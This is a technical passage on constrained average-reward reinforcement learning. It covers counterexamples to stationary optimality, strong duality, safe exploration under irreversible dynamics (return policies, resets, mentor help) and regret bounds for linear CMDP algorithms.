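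In a unichain environment, the solutions of these equations are exactly the visit frequencies that stationary policies can achieve. An optimal stationary policy therefore exists whenever the problem is feasible. The program has one variable for each state–action pair, so it is too large to solve for 10²⁰ states, but it is still useful in proofs.

### An optimum that no stationary policy reaches

The correspondence fails for the two rooms. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it chooses to stay in room 2, and a utility of 1 for each step it chooses to stay in room 1. Moving earns nothing. The run starts in room 1, and the threshold is b = 1/2. Yu and colleagues adapted this problem from *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005).

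A stationary policy is defined by two numbers, the probability α of leaving room 1 and the probability β of leaving room 2. If both are positive, the agent spends a share β/(α + β) of its time in room 1, so

J_g = β(1 − α)/(α + β), J_r = α(1 − β)/(α + β)

Adding the two gives

J_r + J_g = 1 − 2αβ/(α + β)

The last term is the share of steps spent moving. When α and β are both positive, this share is positive, and since J_g must be at least 1/2, J_r is below 1/2. If α = 0, the agent never leaves room 1 and earns no reward. If α is positive and β = 0, it eventually gets stuck in room 2 and violates the constraint. So no stationary policy that satisfies the constraint achieves a reward of 1/2.

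Stationary policies can come as close as they like, however. Set α = ε and β = ε/(1 − 2ε), for some ε below 1/3. Then α + β = 2ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and substitution gives

J_g = 1/2, J_r = (1 − 3ε)/(2(1 − ε)) = 1/2 − ε/(1 − ε)

| α | β | Utility | Reward | Span of the utility bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.389 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0102 | 0.5 | 0.490 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 0.001002 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 499 |

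The reward approaches 1/2 as the agent moves less often, but the limiting policy, which never moves, is worthless here. As moves become rarer, the span of the utility bias, (1 − 2ε)/(2ε), grows without limit because the starting room matters for longer.

A policy that depends on time can reach 1/2 exactly. Mannor and Tsitsiklis let the agent choose room 1 once, room 2 twice, room 1 three times, and so on. After 140 such stretches, or 9,870 steps, the agent has earned 4,831 units of utility and 4,900 of reward, and has spent only 139 steps moving. As the stretches get longer, both averages approach 1/2.

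The two rooms are a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' claim that every weakly communicating constrained problem has an optimal stationary policy whose gain does not depend on the starting state. Yu and colleagues therefore assume separately, for their learning algorithm, that such a policy exists. Tsitsiklis points out that an optimal stationary policy exists whenever the unichain condition holds, and that when the condition fails, some choice of rewards and constraint makes every optimal policy nonstationary.

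A small change to the example shows that the diameter can be smaller than the spans of the best policy, although Wei and colleagues suggest it as an upper bound when those spans are unknown. Suppose that every choice fails with probability 0.01, so that an agent trying to stay moves instead, and one trying to move stays. The environment becomes ergodic, and its diameter is 1.01 steps, the average time an agent takes to change rooms if it keeps trying to move. The best feasible policy is always to try to stay, which gives a reward and a utility of 1/2 each. Under this policy, the agent changes rooms only once in 100 steps on average, so both spans are 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50.

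### Why the multiplier still gives the right value

Primal-dual methods need strong duality between the constrained problem and its multiplier version. In a unichain environment, strong duality follows from the standard theory of linear programs. Whether it held for weakly communicating problems was unclear until 2026, when Yu and colleagues proved that it does for any feasible problem with finitely many states and actions.

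The proof compares two sets. The first contains every x that satisfies all the linear program's conditions except the threshold. This set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The second contains only the visit frequencies that stationary policies produce from the given start. It lies inside the polytope but may have gaps.

For the two rooms, the polytope can be drawn as a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with utility on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. On the sloping edge, the agent spends no time moving. Stationary policies reach the two ends of this edge by staying in one room forever, but they reach no point between them. They reach every other point in the triangle. The set of points they reach is therefore not convex, since it contains both ends of the edge but not the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), which is the optimum.

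Yu and colleagues show that the gaps are always harmless in this way. Stationary policies reach every interior point and every corner of the polytope, so they can miss only boundary points that are not corners.

The interior points are attained by policies built with the same rule that turns a solution of the linear program into a policy. At an interior point, every action that can have a positive frequency has one. The resulting policy therefore uses every available route between the communicating states, so it has a single recurrent class and produces the desired frequencies from any starting state. Each corner is the unique maximum of some linear reward, and an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic stationary solution, so a deterministic stationary policy attains each corner.

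Strong duality then follows in three steps:

1. The best feasible gain over stationary policies equals the optimum of the linear program. If some interior point exceeds the threshold, mix a small amount of it into the optimal x. The mixture is an interior point, so a stationary policy achieves it, and its reward approaches the optimum as the amount shrinks. If no interior point exceeds the threshold, the feasible points form a face of the polytope. The best corner of that face is also a corner of the polytope, so a stationary policy achieves it exactly.

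2. Linear programs have strong duality, so the optimum equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the largest combined objective on the polytope.

3. For a fixed λ, the combined objective is linear in x, so it is largest at a corner. Stationary policies reach all the corners, so restricting the maximum to them changes nothing.

In the two-room example, the combined objective at the corners is λ/2 for staying in room 1, 1 − λ/2 for staying in room 2, and −λ/2 for always moving. The maximum of these three values is minimized at λ = 1, where it equals 1/2. Stationary policies approach this value but never reach it.

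The multiplier gives the right value but doesn't identify a good policy. At λ = 1, an agent can maximise the combined objective by staying in room 1, which earns no reward, or in room 2, which earns no utility. The same problem arose with the alternating server.

The theorem also justifies the benchmark used in regret. The linear program does not depend on the starting state, so the best feasible gain is the same from every start. Yu and colleagues also show that policies with memory cannot exceed this gain, although they can sometimes attain it when stationary policies cannot.

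### Where strong duality stops

The proof relies on linear programs with finitely many variables, so it covers the ten-machine server but not an agent whose state includes a continuous quantity such as temperature. Yu and colleagues leave open the extension to infinite state and action spaces.

They also leave environments that are not weakly communicating unresolved, because the set of achievable frequencies may then be missing more than just a few boundary points. The result cannot hold for all such environments. Suppose a one-way door lets the agent move from room 2 to room 1 but never back, and the agent starts in room 2. A stationary policy that has any chance of leaving will eventually leave, and it then earns no reward in the long run. A policy that never leaves earns no utility. With b = 1/2, the best feasible gain is therefore 0. But the combined objective is at least the larger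 of λ/2 and 1 − λ/2, so its minimum over λ is 1/2, which exceeds the best feasible gain by half the full range of rewards.

Policies with memory close this gap. The agent can toss a coin at the first step to decide whether to stay in room 2 forever or leave at once, which gives an expected average of 1/2 for both reward and utility. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* constructs policies of this type for the general case, in which the agent starts with one stationary policy and switches to another at a random time.

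This solution is unattractive for a safety constraint because half of all runs never earn any utility and the constraint holds only on average over the coin toss. If the toss makes the agent stay, its policy from then on is infeasible. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that in some problems the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal policy should remain optimal at every later state. This problem does not arise when the constraint applies to each individual run.

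Even in a well-behaved environment, duality can fail if the agent is limited to certain policies. Suppose the agent can move freely between the original two rooms but cannot tell which one it is in. At each step it chooses room 2 with probability w and room 1 otherwise. It earns a reward only if it chooses room 2 twice in a row, so J_r = w² and J_g = (1 − w)². With b = 1/2, w can be at most 0.293, and the best feasible reward is 0.086. For any λ, however, the combined objective is largest at w = 0 or w = 1, and the minimum of this largest value over λ is again 1/2. Allowing each choice to fail with a small probability makes the environment ergodic but barely changes these numbers.

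A parameterised policy class can have the same problem, since the frequencies it can produce may not include the interior and corners of the polytope. The example shows that strong duality can't hold for every such class without an error term, although Yu and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues with establishing it for general parameterised policies in ergodic environments. If the class can't closely approximate the policies it leaves out, the gap becomes part of the approximation error.

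## When a mistake cannot be undone

In ergodic, unichain and weakly communicating environments, a wrong action can lose the agent a limited amount of reward, but it can't lower the long-run average reward the agent can still earn. Guarantees that assume these conditions suit recurring but temporary harms, such as late jobs, wasted power or a robot that falls and has to get up. They don't cover avoidable actions that cause permanent harm.

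In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They mean that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy, which is close to the weakly communicating condition and weaker than ergodicity as defined in the previous section. They object that other authors treat this assumption as a harmless technicality, even though most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them.

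An environment can also satisfy the assumption without making the regret guarantee useful. If a machine eventually breaks for good under every policy, the environment is unichain, and the best long-run average reward is whatever a broken machine earns. If that is 0, an agent that breaks the machine on the first step has zero regret.

### Two unmarked doors

Suppose an agent starts in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The room has two unmarked doors. One leads to a room that gives 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a trap that gives 0 forever. Each door is equally likely to be the good one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a similar problem "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

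Nothing the agent sees before it enters depends on which door is which, so any rule for choosing a door has an even chance of picking the trap. If the agent goes through a door after t steps, its expected total reward over T steps is

0.5t + ½ × 1 × (T − t) + ½ × 0 × (T − t) = T/2

Never entering also earns T/2. The best policy takes the good door and has a gain of 1, so the expected regret is T − T/2 = T/2 for every t, and so also for a rule that picks t at random. This is an average over two environments, one with the good door on the left and one with it on the right. Every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of them, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both.

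Better odds of choosing the right door reduce the expected regret but don't make it sublinear. If the agent is 99 percent sure that a door is the right one, entering it at once still has an expected regret of about 0.01T.

The argument does not apply to the γ-regret described earlier, but only because that measure leaves out the harm. The γ-regret stays below 0.5 for an agent that picks a door at random on the first step, although half of all such runs end in the trap.

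Now add a utility of 1 per step outside the trap and 0 inside it, with a threshold of b = 0.9. Entering after t steps gives an expected utility of (T + t)/2, so

expected violation = 0.9T − (T + t)/2 = 0.4T − t/2

For a run of 10,000 steps:

| Choice | Regret, good door | Regret, trap | Violation, good door | Violation, trap | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter after 100 steps | 50 | 9,950 | −1,000 | 8,900 | 3,950 |
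| Enter after 5,000 steps | 2,500 | 7,500 | −1,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Enter after 9,000 steps | 4,500 | 5,500 | −1,000 | 0 | −500 |
| Never enter | 5,000 | 5,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The expected regret is 5,000 in every row, so entering does not reduce regret on average, and it increases the expected violation. An agent that must meet the constraint should stay where it is, and its regret will then certainly be T/2. The violation is zero when the agent enters the trap after 9,000 steps because a surplus again offsets a shortfall.

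The averages also hide differences between runs. Entering earns an average of 0.5 per step over many runs, but each run then earns either 1 or 0 per step. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls reward processes with this kind of split "non-ergodic" and argues that they are common in safe reinforcement learning.

### Staying where a way back exists

No algorithm can succeed in the original setting, so every approach either adds an assumption or gives up some reward. Moldovan and Abbeel restrict exploration to policies from which the agent can probably return to its home state. Their agent has a probabilistic belief about the transitions. A policy is δ-safe if, after a recall at a random time, a return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

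A way back helps only if the agent knows it. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two equally likely environments have different routes home, so an agent that leaves home faces the two-door problem when it tries to return. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel substitute a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The agent plans with average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose it believes with probability 0.8 that it can climb a certain slope on the way home. If the slope is too steep, every attempt will fail, but in the average model each attempt has a separate 0.8 chance of success, so the agent eventually gets home. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32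 per attempt, and the average model predicts 1.25 attempts, so the estimated chance of returning falls by 0.4. The estimated risk is therefore twice the true risk of 0.2, which makes the condition conservative.

They tested the method on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An explorer without the safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its terrain model by 3,214. With the constraint set to δ = 0.98, the reduction was 7,680, and with δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. Here the constraint improved exploration, because a stuck agent learns nothing more. But the method has no regret bound. In the two-door problem, a strict return rule would keep the agent in the start room forever, with a regret of T/2.

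Later work also requires every state along the route to be safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a simulated rover that explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored the need to return was soon stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) solves a similar problem with far less computation. The agent knows the transitions, which are deterministic, but not which states are safe. It starts from a set of states known to be safe and knows the maximum rate L at which safety can change with distance. If h is the safety threshold and a state's safety is at least l with high confidence, then every state within (l − h)/L of it is safe too. With l = 0.8, h = 0.5 and L = 0.2, that distance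 is 1.5. The agent enters such a state only if it can get back through states it has already certified as safe.

With high probability, every state this agent visits is safe, which is a much stronger guarantee than a bound on violation that lets safe steps offset unsafe ones. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method, with no violations. However, it can compute return paths only because it is given the transitions, which other learners in this literature generally lack.

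Two other recent methods relax that requirement. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows random transitions and requires that the agent be able to return after any single unexpected move. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) alternates between enlarging the region where the agent can stay safe and narrowing the set of possible models. Exploration stops when the region can't grow and the set can't shrink any further, even if better rewards lie outside the region.

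### Counting the resets

When a robot falls over, a person can put it back on its feet. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, seek to minimise such interventions, or resets. They divide the run into K episodes of H steps, but each episode starts where the last one ended. Someone moves the agent only if it enters a "reset state", and the agent doesn't know in advance which states those are. They aim for both regret and the number of resets to grow more slowly than K.

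In the two-door problem, a reset from the trap to the start room removes the difficulty. The agent tries a door, and if it lands in the trap, it loses only a few units of reward before the reset lets it take the other door.

Nguyen and Cheng write each episode as a constrained problem in which entering a reset state has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 0. No policy can have fewer than zero resets, so the Slater margin κ is zero and the usual cap on the multiplier is unavailable. The multiplier must also depend on the starting state, because episodes start in different states. They prove that a single policy and a single multiplier function still solve every episode's problem. The proof relies on the cost never being negative and the limit being exactly zero.

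For linear environments, the bound on both the regret and the number of resets is of order (B + 1)√(d³H⁴K). B limits the size of the weights that define the multiplier function, which must also be linear in known features. Since there can be at most one reset per episode, the bound on resets is informative only when the number of episodes, K, exceeds (B + 1)²d³H⁴. With d = 10, H = 10 and B = 1, that is 40 million episodes, before constants and logarithms.

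The result also assumes that from every state in which an episode starts, some policy avoids a reset. Nguyen and Cheng show that it isn't enough for this to hold in the first episode, because a wrong first action could cause a reset to a state where every action leads to another reset. The number of resets would then grow in proportion to the length of the run. The count also doesn't measure severity, since a robot that tips over and one that is destroyed both add 1.

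### Asking for help

An agent that can ask someone which door is safe needs only one question, but in a large environment it is hard to know when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor to show the right action. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into more regions than the agent can ask about and picks the correct action in each region independently, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long run these risks add up to an almost certain catastrophe.

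Plaut, Zhu and Russell get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn from examples, and that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question go to zero as the run gets longer.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions, partly by asking at random times. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for a similar state in which the mentor chose the same action. If there isn't one close enough, it asks. The regret, which compares the agent with the mentor, and the number of questions are both of order

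T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the dimension of the state space. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1. For n = 10 it is about 530,000, so the agent asks on more than half of the steps.

The algorithm never uses the rewards it collects, so the same regret bound holds for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, including utility. So if the mentor's expected average utility meets the threshold b, the agent's expected violation is sublinear, even though the environment contains traps. This result requires a reliably safe mentor and an agent that can measure the similarity between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues describe the equivalent problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem.

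Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor and let the agent abstain. The agent has an existing policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it either follows that policy, which may have an arbitrarily bad result, or abstains and earns 0. It tries the policy only within a limited distance of familiar situations and stops wherever the policy proves harmful. This gives sublinear regret when situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If every situation is far from familiar ones, sublinear regret is impossible, as with the doors, because the agent can find out whether the policy is disastrous only by trying it. The agent's actions don't affect which situations come next, so the model has no trap states. Liaw and Plaut leave those to future work.

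### Making a system recoverable

Defenders of the recovery assumption can reply that many control systems do recover. For example, good scheduling clears the backlog that bad scheduling leaves. Engineers can also make other systems recoverable with backups, spare parts or a person standing by. Nguyen and Cheng point out that people usually reset a robot to a state from which it can carry on. *Learning to Undo* (2025) builds a rollback mechanism into the learning method to reverse poor decisions. On this view, the assumption is a design requirement that the operator must meet before the agent starts learning.

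Even a mistake that can be undone may cause a large loss. Suppose a working machine yields a utility of 1 per step, a broken one yields 0, and a repair takes 1,000 steps on average. Under a policy that never breaks the machine, the span of the utility bias is 1,000, the same as the average repair time, so any bound that grows with the span also grows with the repair time. If a repair took 20,000 steps, a machine that broke during a 10,000-step run would stay broken until the run ended.

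A backup also reverses only what happened inside the system. It can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo a sent message or an injury. An operator can block actions known to be irreversible, so that the guarantee applies to the rest. But Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of forbidden states and actions is not always enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent takes an action. An action with a 0.1 percent chance of permanent damage may be acceptable once, but an agent that takes it 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of causing that damage.

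## Linear models: dividing the run into blocks

Even in an environment that always leaves a way back, the agent has no resets to limit the values it estimates. One solution is to plan as if there were resets, by dividing the T steps into T/H blocks of H steps. In each block, the agent solves a finite-horizon problem that starts from the state where the previous block ended.

Of the efficient methods for linear CMDPs, this one makes the weakest assumptions about the environment. It works in weakly communicating problems, provided that some optimal stationary policy has the same gain from every state. But its guarantees are weaker than √T, at order T^(3/4) or T^(2/3) depending on how the algorithm limits its value estimates.

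### What a block leaves out

As in the comparison with discounting, the expected utility at step t under a stationary policy with constant gain J and bias v is J + E[v(s_t)] − E[v(s_{t+1})]. Adding this up over a block cancels every bias term except the first and the last:

V_H(s) = HJ + v(s) − E[v(s_{H+1})]

Here V_H(s) is the expected total over H steps from state s. Two values of v can differ by at most the span, so

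| V_H(s) − HJ | ≤ span of v

The same holds for reward. The toy server's best policy at b = 0.5 collects an expected 50.8 units of utility in a 100-step block that starts with a short queue, and 49.2 in one that starts with a long queue. HJ is 50 in both cases, and the span is 1.67.

An agent that plans for only H steps ignores what comes afterwards. On the last step of a block, for example, the server gains nothing by spreading the work, because the next queue belongs to another block. The resulting error can reach one span per block, or T/H spans over the whole run. The error per block doesn't grow with H, so longer blocks represent the long run better.

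The lemma also shows why a block algorithm has to let a block's utility fall short of the natural requirement, Hb, by about one span. Here Hb is 50, but the best long-run policy collects only 49.2 when it starts from a long queue. Requiring at least Hb would therefore exclude the policy that regret uses as its benchmark.

The lemma does need the gain to be constant, so it doesn't cover the agent that always stays put in the two-room example.

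### The tabular version

Chen and colleagues adapted this reduction from unconstrained problems to constrained ones. Their algorithm for weakly communicating environments keeps a table of estimated transition probabilities with a margin of error around each. At the start of a block, it solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the relaxed constraint, under the most favourable transition probabilities within those margins. The variables are visit frequencies, as in the linear program described earlier, but each step of the block has its own set.

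The program lets the estimated transition probabilities differ from step to step, although the true ones don't. Requiring the estimates to be the same at every step would make the set of solutions non-convex, and the program would no longer be easy to solve.

The loss from using blocks is of order T/H, and the loss from estimating transitions is of order √(S²AHT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The two are equal when H = (T/(S²A))^(1/3), which gives

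Regret: (1 + span of reward bias) × (S²A)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The bound on violation has the same form but uses the span of the utility bias. Both spans are those of the best feasible policy. The bounds here and below omit constants and logarithms.

As far as Chen and colleagues knew, these were the first valid guarantees for weakly communicating constrained problems. They say that two earlier papers avoid the difficulty of controlling the span only because of a mistake.

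A second version of the algorithm adds a condition to the program that limits the span of the planned values to at most twice the span of the best policy's bias. With blocks of order √T steps, this reduces regret and violation to order √T, but the program can no longer be solved efficiently. Both versions also need a table, so neither can handle the ten-machine server.

### Replacing the table with features

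The second algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues replaces the table with linear features and the linear program with a multiplier. It builds on an episodic method of the same kind. In each block, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates values by least squares, working backwards from the last step of the block to the first. For step h, it looks at every step of all earlier blocks and finds the weights w that best predict, from the features, the reward received plus the estimated value V_{h+1} of the state that followed. It repeats this for utility.

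2. It adds an exploration bonus to each estimate and caps the result at H, the most that a block can yield:

   Q_h(s,a) = min( ⟨w, φ(s,a)⟩ + β √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)), H )

3. It chooses actions with a softmax policy, which gives action a a probability proportional to exp( α [ Q_r(s,a) + λ Q_g(s,a) ] ). A larger α makes the policy closer to always taking the best action. The values V_r and V_g of a state are the averages of Q_r and Q_g under this policy.

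4. After the block, it adjusts the multiplier:

   new λ = λ + η ( Hb − ρ − V_g,1(s) ), clipped to the range from 0 to 2/κ

In the bonus, Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the steps in the data. If each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, the square root is 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. With general features, the square root is larger when the data contain less information about the direction φ(s,a), so the agent can be confident about a pair it has never tried if it has tried pairs with similar features.

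The data from all positions in a block go into a single matrix Λ, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the position. The episodic method keeps a separate matrix for each position, and pooling the data improves its bound by a factor of √H.

In the last step, V_g,1(s) is the estimated utility of the block from its first state s, and ρ is the allowance for the shortfall. Ghosh and colleagues set ρ to the larger of two numbers. The first is the span of the best policy's utility bias, so that the best policy satisfies the relaxed constraint. The second is the span for the policy with Slater margin κ, minus κ, so that this policy still exceeds the relaxed threshold comfortably. For the server, the first number is 1.67 and the second is 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25, so ρ = 2.25. The published pseudocode has b where the block constraint requires Hb − ρ.

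The update uses the estimated utility, not the utility the agent collected. The bonus pushes this estimate up, so λ tends to rise too slowly while data are scarce. The analysis attributes the resulting violation to learning.

### Why the policy has to be smooth

The algorithm uses a softmax policy because of a difficulty in the proof. The regression in step 1 predicts V_{h+1}, which the agent computed from the same data, so the regression's errors are not independent noise and the usual bounds don't apply.

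The standard remedy is to prove the error bound for every value function the algorithm could produce. There are infinitely many, but proving the bound for a finite set that comes close to all of them is enough. The squared error bound then grows with the logarithm of the set's size, so the argument works as long as this logarithm stays small.

Without a constraint, the policy can be greedy, so the value of a state is the largest Q over the actions. If every Q changes by at most 0.001, so does the largest. A finite set that covers the Q functions therefore also covers the values.

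With a constraint, the agent needs separate values for reward and utility, but it chooses actions by their combined value. For example, when the server has a short queue, the q values of its best policy are 0.33 for reward and 0.83 for utility if it uses the fastest machine, and 0.07 and 1.17 if it spreads. The combined values are equal at λ = 0.8. A greedy agent uses the fastest machine at λ = 0.799 and spreads at λ = 0.801, so its utility value jumps from 0.83 to 1.17 while the combined value barely changes. Utility values can jump like this between neighbouring members of a set that covers the Q functions, no matter how finely it covers them.

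A softmax policy removes the jump. With α = 10, the same change in λ raises the probability of spreading from 0.499 to 0.501, and the utility value rises by less than 0.001.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes an inferior action, which lowers the combined value by at most log(A)/α per step. Ghosh and colleagues choose α so that the total loss over the run is 2(1 + 2/κ + H)√T. This has the same dependence on H and T as the loss from learning, so it doesn't change the order of the final bound.

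### Where the exponent 3/4 comes from

The regret has three parts: the loss from using blocks, which is at most T/H times the span of the reward bias; the loss from learning within blocks; and chance variation of order √(TH), which is never the largest of the three.

The learning loss is roughly the sum of all the bonuses the agent uses. With d features in a table, each pair gets about T/d visits, and the sum of 1/√n over those visits is about 2√(T/d). Over all d pairs this comes to 2√(dT), and the same order holds for general features. The factor β must be of order dH, because the values being estimated can be as large as H. The product is

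dH × √(dT) = √(d³TH²)

Longer blocks reduce the first part and increase the second. Ignoring the span, they are equal when

T/H = H √(d³T), so H² = √T / d^(3/2) and H = T^(1/4) / d^(3/4)

Substituting this back gives T/H = (dT)^(3/4), which is the order of the regret bound. The violation has the same form, except that the relaxed constraint makes the loss from using blocks ρT/H, so the violation is also of order (dT)^(3/4). For the server, with d = 4 and a run of 100 million steps, H is about 35.

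When Ghosh and colleagues published this result, it was the first sublinear guarantee for an efficient algorithm on linear CMDPs in an unbroken run. It also improved on the tabular bound of order T^(5/6) that Wei and colleagues had proved, under a stronger assumption about the environment, for a method that doesn't estimate transition probabilities.

The tabular algorithm does better because its learning loss grows only with √H. It estimates one set of transition probabilities and uses it at every step of the block. In a linear model, estimating the transition probabilities is impractical, so the agent has to estimate H different value functions, each with values up to H.

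### Clipping the values to the span

By the lemma, the values of different states differ by at most twice the span, however long the block, even though the values themselves can be as large as H. Over a block of 100 steps, for example, the server's best policy has a utility value of about 50 from either state, and the two values differ by only 1.67. Only these differences matter for learning, because adding the same constant to every state's value doesn't change which action is best.

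Yu and colleagues use this in an algorithm with the same blocks. Each block has a single reward function, r + λg, with λ fixed for the duration of the block. The agent again works backwards, but before each regression it subtracts the smallest value over all states from V_{h+1}, and it adds this value back afterwards. It then takes the largest Q over the actions and clips the result:

V_h(s) = min( max over a of Q_h(s,a), m + 2ζ )

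where m is the smallest value of that maximum over all states, and

ζ = span of reward bias + (2/κ) × span of utility bias

Both spans are those of the best feasible policy, and λ never exceeds 2/κ, so that policy's combined values differ by at most 2ζ across states. Clipping therefore can't push an estimate below the policy's true value. The proof depends on the estimates exceeding that value.

For the server, the spans are 0.67 and 1.67 and κ is 0.25, so ζ = 0.67 + 8 × 1.67 ≈ 14. Clipped values therefore differ by at most 28. Without clipping, the only limit is H(1 + 2/κ), which is 900 for a block of 100 steps.

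The factor β in the bonus shrinks from order dH to order d(ζ + 1), and the main part of the learning loss becomes (ζ + 1)√(d³T), which doesn't depend on H. A smaller part, (ζ + 1)d²H, remains because the agent updates its data only between blocks, and in about d log T blocks the new data change Λ so much that the bonuses are out of date.

This algorithm can use a greedy policy. It estimates only the combined value, which is a maximum over actions, so the simple covering argument works again. It does not estimate utility separately because its multiplier update, the same one used for the server at the start, depends only on the utility the agent collected in the block.

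Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a small problem with eight states, in four runs of 1,000 blocks each. With clipping, regret and violation grew sublinearly, while the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues did little better than choosing actions at random. Yu and colleagues attribute this to that algorithm's large bonus, and a rough calculation supports them. With β = dH, the bonuses over a whole block add up to more than H until the agent has tried each state-action pair about d²H² times, which is 19,600 times for d = 4 and H = 35. Until then, most estimates are stuck at the cap, so the softmax policy gives the actions about the same probability.

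However, the experiment is limited evidence for the theorem, because Yu and colleagues adjusted the clipping range to the current multiplier, which the theorem does not cover. The test problem also had only eight states, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works in a large one.

### One bound on the combination

The analysis first bounds regret and violation together. For every fixed λ between 0 and 2/κ,

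Regret + λ × Violation ≤ ζT/H + (ζ + 1)(√(d³T) + d²H) + λ²/(2η) + ηHT/2

The first term is the loss from using blocks and the second is the learning loss. The last two come from the multiplier. To derive them, let λ_k be the multiplier in block k and c_k the shortfall Hb minus the utility collected. The update rule gives

(λ_{k+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_k − λ)² + 2η(λ_k − λ)c_k + η²c_k²

Adding this up over all blocks cancels most of the squares. What remains, starting from λ₁ = 0, is

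Σ (λ − λ_k) c_k ≤ λ²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ c_k²

The left side is the difference between penalizing the agent's shortfalls with the fixed weight λ and with the changing weights λ_k. Each c_k is at most H in size and there are T/H blocks, so the last sum is at most HT.

A small η makes the first multiplier term large because the multiplier takes a long time to reach the right level, while a large η makes the second term large because the multiplier changes too much in response to each block. The best compromise is η = 2/(κ√(HT)), and the sum of the two terms is then at most (2/κ)√(HT).

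### Separating regret from violation

Setting λ = 0 in the combined bound gives a bound on regret. Call the right side Δ. For violation, set λ = 2/κ and rearrange:

(2/κ) × Violation ≤ Δ − Regret

This inequality is useless if regret can be very negative, as it is when the server always uses the fastest machine. Without another limit on the violation, it would allow the violation to grow in proportion to T. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on regret.

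Duality provides one. If λ* is the optimal multiplier, then with high probability

Regret ≥ −λ* × Violation − (a term of order √T)

So the agent can gain at most λ* units of reward per unit of violation, apart from chance and a small effect of the starting state. For the server, λ* is 0.8, and the two extreme schedulers have regrets of −20 and 20 over 100 steps, exactly −0.8 times their violations of 25 and −25.

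To prove the lower bound, Yu and colleagues treat r + λ*(g − b) as the reward of an unconstrained problem. By the strong duality theorem described earlier, the best gain in this problem is J_r*. The Bellman equation for the best policy then implies that, for every state and action,

r(s,a) + λ*( g(s,a) − b ) + E[v(s′)] − v(s) ≤ J_r*

where v is the bias function of the unconstrained problem. Adding this up along the agent's actual path gives the result, because the v terms cancel except for one span and some random variation. If strong duality failed by an amount δ, the right side would be J_r* + δ. The lower bound on regret would fall by δT, and the bound on violation would become linear in T.

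Combining the two inequalities gives

(2/κ − λ*) × Violation ≤ Δ + (a term of order √T)

The optimal multiplier is at most 1/κ, so the bracket is at least 1/κ, and the violation is at most κ times the right side. The algorithm lets the multiplier go up to 2/κ because with a cap of 1/κ, the bracket could be zero and the inequality would not bound the violation.

Ghosh and colleagues separate their two bounds in a similar way, but they use duality for the finite-horizon problem of each block.

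### Why the blocks stay short

With the best η, the terms that matter for the choice of H are ζT/H and (2/κ)√(HT). Ignoring ζ and κ, they are equal when

T/H = √(HT), so H³ = T and H = T^(1/3)

Both are then of order T^(2/3). In full, the bounds are

Regret: (ζ + 2/κ) T^(2/3) + (ζ + 1)(√(d³T) + d²T^(1/3))

Violation: κ times the regret bound, plus a term of order √T

The number of features, d, appears only in the lower-order terms, although √(d³T) remains larger than T^(2/3) until T exceeds d⁹. As the Slater margin κ approaches zero, the regret bound grows like 1/κ, but the leading factor of the violation bound, κζ + 2, approaches 2 plus twice the span of the utility bias.

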